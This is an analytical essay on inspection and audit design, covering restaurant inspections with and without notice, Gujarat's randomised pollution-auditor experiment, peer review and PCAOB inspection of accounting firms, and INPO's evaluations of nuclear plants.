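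The health benefits are much less certain. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate that better scheduling could prevent 19 million foodborne illnesses. That is about 40% of the 48 million cases that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates occur each year. It's hard to believe that citing about a tenth more violations in restaurants would have such a large effect.

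### Announced visits that teach

Two health departments that deliberately announced inspections reported improvements, although notice looks harmful in Los Angeles and Arizona. In 2010 the Salt Lake Valley Health Department in Utah randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and kept the others on the usual unannounced ones. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89% and the odds of an equipment cleanliness violation by 81%. If half the restaurants had a hygiene violation at the start, an 89% fall in the odds would leave about 10% with one. The unannounced group showed no significant change.

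Random assignment is a strength, but the pilot compared each group with its own past. A statistically significant change in one group but not the other doesn't by itself prove that the groups differed, although a fall as large as 89% is hard to dismiss.

Reske, Jenkins and colleagues (2007), in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, studied a similar programme in Minneapolis. Inspectors began each announced visit with a long interview about the hazards in that particular kitchen, then walked through it as usual. They were supposed to return unannounced within a year. Inspectors cited 43% of managers for not knowing enough about preventing foodborne disease at unannounced visits before the programme reached a restaurant, and 30% at unannounced visits afterwards. Citations for cross-contamination, such as letting raw meat touch salad, fell from 20%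 to 9%. Neither rate fell significantly at restaurants that had no announced visit.

The evidence from Minneapolis is weaker than that from the Utah pilot because inspectors had some freedom to choose which restaurants to visit first, and the ones they chose already had more violations of several kinds. Some of those restaurants would probably have improved anyway. If the same inspector made both visits, she may also have paid less attention on the second, as in Florida. But less attention should have reduced every kind of citation, and citations for food kept too warm stayed at 24%.

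Complaints of foodborne illness rose from 14.6 to 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months after announced visits but barely changed at other restaurants. Reske and colleagues note that the restaurants with announced visits were larger and served more people. That helps explain why they had more complaints, but not why complaints increased. Inspectors had been encouraging restaurants to report illness, which might explain the increase. There were too few confirmed outbreaks to tell whether the food had become safer.

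Announced visits can both hide violations and teach kitchens to avoid them, and the studies measured these effects at different times. The Los Angeles and Arizona studies found low counts at inspections that kitchens could see coming, while the Minneapolis study found improvement at a later visit that restaurants did not expect. The announced visits in Minneapolis also had low counts, with a median of two critical violations compared with four at earlier unannounced visits. Reske and colleagues attribute this to inspectors' emphasis on education over enforcement, but kitchens cleaning up for the day would produce the same result.

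It also makes sense that interviews and advance notice affected different violations. A manager who doesn't know how cross-contamination happens can learn in an interview. Most managers presumably know that a fridge should be cold, so notice mainly gives them time to fix a warm one before the inspector looks. The Arizona calls included no comparable interview, and they led to no lasting improvement in compliance with the five rules Makofske tracked.

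The evidence that notice hides violations is stronger than the evidence that staff learn from announced visits. The evidence on hidden violations comes from thousands of kitchens in three places, and much of it compares inspections of the same kitchen. The evidence on learning comes from one randomised pilot and 157 follow-up inspections in Minneapolis. A health department could still use both kinds of visit, as Minneapolis did, if it treated the announced one as advice and left its findings out of the restaurant's score. It would be better to send a different inspector for the unannounced visit, since she would be seeing the kitchen for the first time.

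## Pollution audits in Gujarat and who pays the auditor

Public agencies inspect nursing homes and restaurants, and the businesses can't choose their inspectors. In many other industries, the audited firm hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to someone more lenient. In Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

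The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's own inspections were not enough, and required highly polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the board. The written rules looked strict, since an audit firm couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

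But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use, and its review of them was mostly a formality. Manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the board did nothing with the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court ruled against them in 2010 and told the board to put the data to "meaningful use".

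### The audit experiment

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept whoever was chosen. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, whatever the report contained. This was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.

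Engineers from independent colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never audited plants of this type, so they weren't competing for the same clients. Auditors knew about the back-checks, but in the first year nobody specified a penalty for doing badly on them.

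In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor on the average difference between his readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The same colleges also back-checked some of the other plants near the end of the second year, to find out how accurate audits were under the old rules. The researchers didn't warn those plants' auditors that this might happen.

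### What the back-checks found

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter from their boilers. Most of those readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. The table shows the results for this pollutant and for all pollutants together.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
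|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Particulates: just below the limit, according to auditors | 73.0% | 39.1% |
| Particulates: just below the limit, according to back-checks | 18.9% | 14.5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance, measured as the gap between auditors' reports and back-checks, by 81%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. The 95% confidence interval for this 23.4-point fall is about 16 to 31 points. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison if the kinds of plants that failed to file differed between the groups. When Duflo and colleagues weighted the data so that the plants that filed resembled the whole sample, the fall was 19 points.

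Even if auditors reported honestly, plants may have caused part of the gap by cutting emissions for the audit. They knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checker was, and polluters near Zou's air monitors made similar cuts on monitored days. But plants under the new rules could do this too, and they had more reason to because they couldn't choose a lenient auditor. Temporary cuts also wouldn't explain how auditors could do the work for less than it cost.

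Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules, so the difference wasn't simply because the new rules attracted more honest auditors.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with a confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, a fall of that size would lower biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, by about 43 milligrams per litre. These plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

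This estimate is much less reliable than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations and high levels of other pollutants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

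The reduction seems to have come almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which fits the way the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. When the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. A plant slightly above the limit was therefore unlikely to face these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly.

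Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that having someone other than the plant pay the auditor is enough by itself. The fee also almost doubled, which may have let auditors take measurements they had been skipping because they couldn't afford them.

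Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A fixed fee doesn't help much if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor. If nobody checks his work, a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe, and he can also collect a higher fee while he keeps inventing the readings.

The accuracy bonus is easier to assess than the other changes because it started a year later. The pollution reported by auditors working under the new rules gradually fell during 2009. When the bonus began, it rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.44. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen only at those plants and just then, so Duflo and colleagues infer that the bonus made auditors report more accurately.

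That is plausible, but nobody randomised the bonus, and other things changed at about the same time. The researchers had applied the scoring formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, so auditors also learned how they compared with the back-checks. Auditors were also randomly reallocated, which may also have mattered, since in Florida's restaurants a new inspector found more violations even without a bonus.

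The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker still. In the last season, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their plants had recently been back-checked. They had probably realised that plants under the old rules were no longer exempt from back-checks.

### Extra inspections at random

The same team also tested whether the board should inspect more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) took 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment, and doubled the rate of inspections by the board's own staff at a randomly chosen half of them.

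The extra inspections achieved little. Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that, among plants that had not also received a reminder letter about the rules, extra inspections raised the share of readings within the limit by 2.5 percentage points, from 59.5%, and lowered average pollution by 0.016 standard deviations. Neither change is statistically significant. The reminder letter had no significant effect either. The officials who decided on penalties weren't told which plants were getting extra visits, and they responded to similar findings in much the same way whether or not a plant was getting them. So the weak result probably isn't due to officials ignoring the extra reports.

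Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on these visits than on visits to plants that officials had chosen. When officials could choose freely, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Since the board mostly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, a random visit rarely gave an ordinary plant a strong reason to change.

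Duflo and colleagues then used a model to simulate both approaches, and estimated that the officials' inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The model assumes that officials choose plants to reduce pollution as much as possible, given what they know, so it can't show whether officials abuse their discretion, for instance by sparing plants with political connections. The finding that officials' own visits caught more extreme violators doesn't depend on that assumption.

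### Random and targeted coverage

Random inspections did badly at reducing pollution in Gujarat, but they also serve other purposes. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters. Officials have time for 20 visits a year and a list of 20 suspects that includes 7 of the 10. They would find 7 extreme polluters by visiting every suspect, compared with an average of 2 by choosing from all 100 plants at random.

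However, officials who visit only suspects will never find the other three plants, which may realize that they won't be inspected. The results also overstate how common extreme pollution is in the industry, because 35% of inspections find it but only 10% of plants cause it.

A mixture avoids the worst of this but has drawbacks. If officials visit 15 of the suspects and five randomly chosen plants from outside the list, they find about 5.4 extreme polluters on average. Every plant outside the list has a 1 in 16 chance of a visit each year. But there is only an 18% chance that each year's five random visits will find any of the three hidden polluters, so it may take officials a long time to learn what the list misses.

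How much to randomise depends on how good the list is. Officials who have inspected an industry for years may have a fairly good one, but a regulator new to the industry may have no useful list, and random visits would help it build one. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide some of that information, since they cover many plants and would show officials where to send their own inspectors.

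### What Gujarat adopted

3ie, a non-profit that supports impact evaluations, helped to fund the audit experiment. Its report *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) describes what happened afterwards. The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and the changes took effect in January 2015. Gujarat adopted random assignment and set fees, but by 2019 it had not adopted on-site back-checks, and officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves. A former official said that the board had at first taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suggests that the obstacle may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

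The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme but changed nothing. As of 2019, their rules only required plants to certify their own compliance once a year.

There is some evidence that problems with Gujarat's audits have continued. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reviewed environmental audits of 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report, CAG found that auditors' air readings didn't match data from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors at the plants.

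The mismatches CAG found aren't a test of the reform, because pollution varies from day to day and CAG doesn't say how large they were. Its sample also included power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered smaller plants. But CAG's figures help explain why the board might struggle to run back-checks. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although the number of plants the board regulated had been growing for years.

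India's national government has since adopted part of the idea. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 call for assigning registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that the government left the method of assignment, the fees and the payment process to later guidelines. Those guidelines will determine how closely the national system resembles the one that worked in the experiment.

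### Audits without an agreed instrument

A smokestack reading is unusually easy to check. Two teams using the same equipment at the same spot should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Many other audits depend on judgement, for example about whether a hospital manages its risks well, or whether the safeguards of an AI company that pays its own evaluators are good enough.

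The conflict of interest probably carries over to such audits, and it may be worse there, because a lenient opinion is harder to expose than an invented number. For example, Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

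Random assignment and outside payment can also work for judgements, but they need enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and an audit took about three days on site. Some fields have only a few qualified assessors, and an assessor may need months to understand a client's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

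Back-checks are harder to transfer to audits that rely on judgement. If a second assessor disagrees with the first, the first may have been lenient, or the two may see the case differently. Suppose honest assessors agree with a second opinion 80% of the time and lenient ones 60%. A regulator who back-checks five judgements by each assessor, and penalises anyone with fewer than four agreements, will penalise 26% of honest assessors and miss 34% of lenient ones. The Gujarat readings were noisy too, but each audit produced readings for several pollutants, and random errors tended to cancel out in the average.

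A bonus for agreeing with the second assessor could also give assessors a reason to leave out anything unusual they noticed, because it would pay them to predict what their colleague will think.

The regulator can still check the factual parts of the work, such as whether the auditor opened the files, held the interviews and ran the tests. These checks alone might have exposed auditors in Gujarat who reported measurements they had never taken.

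It can also look for bias across a whole group of audits. A lottery could decide which firms choose their own assessors and which have assessors assigned by the regulator. If the firms that chose their own consistently got better marks, that would be good evidence that choosing the assessor affects the verdict, even if nobody could prove any particular judgement wrong.

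## Accounting firms reviewed by competitors and by a regulator

An audit of a company's accounts depends heavily on the auditor's judgement of whether management's estimates are reasonable and whether she has seen enough evidence to say so. Investors don't see her working papers, so somebody else has to check her work. In the United States, accounting firms checked one another from the late 1970s until 2002, when the collapse of the energy trader Enron helped to discredit the system. Since then, a regulator has inspected the firms that audit public companies.

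### How firms reviewed each other

After several alleged audit failures in the 1970s, Congress held hearings on whether to regulate auditors more closely. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's membership body, responded with a voluntary system. Firms that joined had to undergo a *peer review*, an inspection by other accounting firms, every three years. By 2001 about 1,200 firms belonged, including nearly all those that audited public companies.

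Reviewers examined a firm's quality controls, the policies and checks meant to keep its audits sound. One control required a second partner to look over each public company's audit before the firm issued its audit report. Reviewers also read a sample of audits to see whether staff had followed the policies. Their report on the firm could be unmodified (the best result), modified or adverse, and they often added a letter of comments. A committee of the profession considered every review report and could request remedies, such as hiring an outside consultant.

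Anyone could read the report, the letter and the firm's reply in a public file, which went online in December 2001. Access to the reviewers' working papers was more limited. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, could see them, as could staff of the Public Oversight Board, a five-member body that the profession had set up and funded to supervise the system. According to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), its staff visited 48 reviews of smaller firms with public clients in the 2000–01 review year and read the full working papers for 99 others.

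### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. It earned about $1 million a week from Enron in audit and consulting fees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). Deloitte, another of the five, reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems.

In November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present the findings of its next review of Andersen, Enron announced that it would restate four years of audited accounts. Deloitte extended the review to a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which it hadn't previously selected. It also looked at how Houston and three other offices handled the kinds of transactions behind the restatement, such as those involving special purpose entities, which can keep debts off a company's balance sheet.

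Deloitte did not examine Andersen's audits of Enron. Peer reviews normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, and investors had sued Andersen over Enron shortly after the restatement.

Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified report. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that the review covered 240 audits and quotes Andersen calling it "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history". Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte also criticized poor documentation on some audits, weak communication with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters that managers sign to confirm what they have told the auditor. The Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review and agreed with the result.

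The unmodified report was strictly consistent with the failure at Enron, because a peer review judged a firm's system of quality control, and the Public Oversight Board stressed that a favourable opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit. But an investor deciding whether to trust accounts that Andersen had signed would have learned little from the report.

### Why the reviews were favourable

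Peer reviewers sometimes criticised large firms. Ernst & Young gave McGladrey & Pullen, a firm below the top five, a modified report the same year Deloitte passed Andersen. However, the three reviews of top-five firms in 2000–02 all ended in unmodified reports. According to an SEC staff report described by CNNMoney (2002) and first covered by the Wall Street Journal, reviews of the five often contained what the staff considered major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored.

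One explanation is that only a few firms had the staff to review a very large one, so a harsh reviewer could expect a harsh review in return. Competition might have encouraged harsh reviews, since Deloitte could have won clients from a disgraced Andersen. But the reviewed firm was also the reviewer's client. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Oversight Board as their primary client instead, and the profession's peer review committee refused. Reviewers also discussed some draft reports with the reviewed firms before the board saw them.

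The evidence that firms were lenient with each other is mostly circumstantial. The Public Oversight Board wrote that peer review had lost credibility because people perceived it as "clubby" and not rigorous enough. This perception does not show that reviewers held back criticism to protect themselves.

The reviews' narrow scope is easier to establish. A reviewer could find a bad audit and still conclude that the firm's system was sound. That conclusion was reasonable if the bad audit was a rare lapse, but it meant a firm with good manuals and a few disastrous audits could pass.

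Leaving out audits under litigation made reviewers even less likely to find bad audits, because investors usually sue over audits that seem to have gone wrong. Reviewers couldn't find the excluded audits by opening more of the remaining files, just as they can't when a firm leaves bad files off its list.

A separate committee of the profession did consider allegations from lawsuits. Of 177 closed cases it summarised, 65 had indications of management fraud, and in 34 of those it questioned the auditors' work. But it didn't meet the people who had done the audits and only occasionally read their working papers. The profession's disciplinary body then put off its own investigations until the litigation ended, often for several years.

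Defenders of peer review could point out that between 1978 and mid-2001, after reviews, the peer review committee arranged outside oversight of firms' internal monitoring 476 times and required firms to hire an outside consultant 137 times. These remedies are evidence that reviewers found problems, but not that audits improved afterwards. The Oversight Board still believed that peer review was improving audits, but in the same report it proposed to replace peer review for firms with more than 100 public clients with annual reviews by employees of an independent institute.

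The board's experience helps explain this. In May 2000 the profession refused to pay for special reviews, requested by the SEC, of whether firms were financially independent of their clients. An internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had already found more than 8,000 violations of independence rules. The firms later agreed to more limited reviews, but by January 2002 they hadn't handed over documents the board had requested the previous July. The board voted that month to disband, partly because of this delay and partly because the SEC had planned a new system without consulting it.

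### Inspection by the PCAOB

Later in 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises. The PCAOB must inspect accounting firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It now inspects six firms every year. The four largest, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC. The Big Four's clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

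The PCAOB reviews each firm's system of quality control and a selection of its audits. NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member*, an interview by an association of company directors, puts the usual number at 50 to 60 audits at each Big Four firm and about 30 at the next tier. Inspectors choose some audits at random but most by risk, using economic analysis, industry trends and unusual features of particular companies. Within each audit they concentrate on certain areas, most often revenue.

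The PCAOB publishes only part of what it finds. Part I.A of each report covers audits in which the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Part II covers problems with the firm's quality controls and stays confidential unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months.

This gives firms a reason to cooperate, but it can also delay disclosure to investors. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reports on the first such release about a Big Four firm. The PCAOB inspected Deloitte in 2007 and found "cause for concern" in its quality controls, but the public didn't learn of this until four years later.

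### Deficiency rates and what they measure

The usual summary of an inspection is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The table below uses figures from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Years are those in which the inspections took place. The 2025 rate for all six firms comes from adding up their individual results.

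| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 12.5% | 312 |

These rates don't estimate the share of a firm's audits that are deficient. Choosing risky audits overstates the problem, as visiting only suspected polluters would, and the reported rate also depends on the mix of audits inspectors choose. Suppose a firm has 100 risky audits and 900 ordinary ones. If 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the ordinary ones are deficient, the true rate is 7.5%. Inspectors who choose 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones will report a rate of about 25% on average. If they choose 20 risky and 44 ordinary ones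 the next year, the average reported rate falls to about 13%, although the firm's work hasn't changed.

Inspectors examine only part of each audit, which lowers the rate of deficiencies they find because they can't detect problems in areas they didn't examine. At EY in 2025, they looked at revenue in 42 of the 64 audits and at inventory in 20.

The randomly chosen audits would give a fairer estimate, but a very rough one. If inspectors chose 10 of a firm's audits at random and found one deficient, the 95% confidence interval for the firm's deficiency rate would run from 0.3% to 45%. Combining results from several firms or years would narrow the interval.

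### The fall in 2025

The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, so the recent improvement partly reverses an earlier decline. Still, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) estimates that a change as large as the single-year drop from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the drop could reflect better audits, gentler inspections or a different choice of audits to inspect.

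EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A sceptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that firms may have persuaded the PCAOB's board or the SEC to remove findings. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report and can ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. In 2025, all four firms' reports had the same date. In 2026, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which might mean that some firms contested their findings. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement, but not of this one.

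The blog acknowledges that this is speculation, and some evidence is against it. In 2025, before most of the current board was appointed, the PCAOB's acting chair announced that preliminary results for the large firms were improving. Rates also fell a lot at BDO and Grant Thornton, which presumably have less political influence than the Big Four, though a general relaxation of inspections could explain that too. The law keeps the drafts and the challenges confidential, so outsiders can't settle the question by comparing the drafts with the published reports.

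### Whether inspection improves audits

Inspections can improve even the audits that inspectors never review, because a team that doesn't know whether its file will be chosen has a reason to do every audit well. *Looking to the Future*, a speech on the PCAOB's website, argues that inspections have this effect, and that firms also improve their quality controls to keep criticism of those controls out of the public part of the inspection report.

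Falling deficiency rates are consistent with this argument but don't test it, because they cover only the audits that inspectors chose. A firm can often guess which clients look risky and give those audits its best staff. Its inspection results would then improve while its other audits stayed the same or got worse. A better test would compare similar firms that differ in how closely the PCAOB inspects them, using a measure that exists for every audit, such as how often companies later have to correct their accounts.

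The published rates are also a poor guide to the value of yearly inspections. In 2024 the rate was 26% at the six firms inspected yearly, while the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives 39% for all inspected firms. Firms inspected less often must therefore have done considerably worse than the six. But they are also much smaller and have fewer specialists, so the gap might exist even if the PCAOB inspected every firm on the same schedule. Yearly inspection doesn't guarantee good results, since BDO's rate was 60% that year.

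Comparing firms just above and just below the 100-client threshold would be fairer. A firm with 105 public clients is inspected yearly and one with 95 less often, but the two should otherwise be similar in most respects. If the larger firm's clients had to correct their accounts less often, yearly inspection would be a plausible reason. However, few firms are that close to the threshold, so any estimate of the effect would be imprecise, and a firm could turn away clients to stay below the threshold.

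### The value of a secret list

Large accounting firms know that inspectors will come every year, but they aren't supposed to know which audits the inspectors will examine. Keeping that selection secret matters more than keeping the date secret, which would achieve little. KPMG staff undermined this protection by obtaining the PCAOB's confidential list of audits it planned to inspect.

An example shows how much such a list can help a firm. Suppose the firm has 800 audits, 20% of them deficient, and inspectors will open 64. Before they arrive, the firm has time to recheck 64 files and can repair any deficiency it finds.

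| | Firm picks 64 files at random | Firm has the list |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient files repaired, on average | 13 | 13 |
| Deficient files remaining | 147 | 147 |
| True deficiency rate afterwards | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Rate that inspectors find, on average | 18.4% | 0% |

The firm does the same amount of work and repairs the same number of files whether or not it has the list. The inspection still gives an accurate picture on average if the firm doesn't have the list, but if it does, inspectors find nothing wrong even though almost one audit in five is deficient. The repairs also come too late for investors who have already relied on the auditor's opinion.

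Even without a leak, a firm can predict much of the inspection list if inspectors always choose the riskiest clients and the firm can identify them. Random selections help because the firm can't predict them, although they find fewer deficiencies. Choosing files late leaves the firm less time to prepare, and a regulator that discovers a leak can draw a new list. The PCAOB has less flexibility with a small firm, where a few files may cover most of the clients.

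### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to reduce its staff. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new board members (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). Logothetis worked at EY for 40 years before retiring in 2019. In August 2026 the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

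Logothetis wants inspections to focus more on firms' systems of quality control and less on individual audits. The basis for this is a new standard, QC 1000, which requires firms to design a quality control system around their own risks, evaluate it every year and report the result to the PCAOB. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved amendments to the standard on 2 November 2026. The amendments did not change the standard's effective date of 15 December, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026).

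The argument for the change is that bad audits often result from problems elsewhere in the firm. In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, published in June, Logothetis calls the existing approach "largely reactive" and says that examining governance, culture and monitoring would help the PCAOB act earlier. An inspector who finds that a firm trains its staff badly can ask it to fix the training, which may improve hundreds of audits she would never have time to read.

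Peer reviewers also concentrated on quality controls, and Deloitte passed Andersen's after reading 240 of its audits. That was almost four times as many as the PCAOB inspected at each Big Four firm in 2025, though Deloitte may have read them in less depth. The PCAOB is better placed than a competitor to act on what it finds, because the firms it inspects don't inspect it in return. But it would still have to judge from policies and interviews whether a firm's quality controls work, and a firm can make both look good even if its audits are poor.

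Another PCAOB speech, *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, supports more attention to quality control but warns against abandoning the current approach before knowing whether reviews of individual audits have been the main cause of improvement. That seems sensible, especially since the PCAOB could review both quality control and individual audits. Logothetis himself has said that inspectors might examine more audits under the new approach, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

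He also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients. Firms know their clients well, so this could direct inspectors to problems they would otherwise miss. It would also let a firm influence, and more easily predict, which audits inspectors open. The PCAOB could limit this problem by continuing to choose some audits at random from a complete list of the firm's public clients, which it can check against company filings.

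The public may learn less under the new approach, because inspection reports keep criticism of quality controls confidential but make deficiencies in individual audits public. If inspectors spend more time on quality controls and review fewer audit files, investors will have less information about each firm. They will also find it harder to compare the new deficiency rates with those in the table above, because a lower rate could reflect the change in method.

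## Nuclear plants inspected by other operators

American accounting firms reviewed one another for more than 20 years, and the system lost much of its credibility after Enron collapsed. Companies that run nuclear plants have also inspected one another since the early 1980s, and their system has a much better reputation. One likely reason is that a nuclear company has more to lose when another one fails.

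In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government regulation. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the utilities recognised that the actions of any one of them affect all the others. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It wrote that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

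An invented example shows why the utilities needed an organisation for this. Suppose bad management at one plant creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost each of 25 other utilities $2 billion in closures and new rules. Each utility's expected cost is $2 million a year. If fixing the plant costs $10 million a year, none of them will pay alone, but they all gain if they split the bill at $400,000 each.

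### How an evaluation works

Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and members' chief executives sit on its board. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO helped write.

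INPO traditionally evaluated each plant about every two years with a team of around 20. According to the oil spill commission, a third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks analysing data the plant has sent and two weeks on site. They then take a week or two to write the report and review it with INPO's president.

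The team compares the plant with standards that often go beyond what the law requires. Its members follow people at work, watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observe refuelling shutdowns. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, told workers at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York that 20 evaluators had followed jobs in every group on the site and found five strengths and two areas for improvement.

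At an exit meeting, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, often including impressions too subjective for the written report. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). When the commission described the system, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4.

Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them the rating of every plant. Any executive whose plant is rated 4 must explain the rating on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants rated 1.

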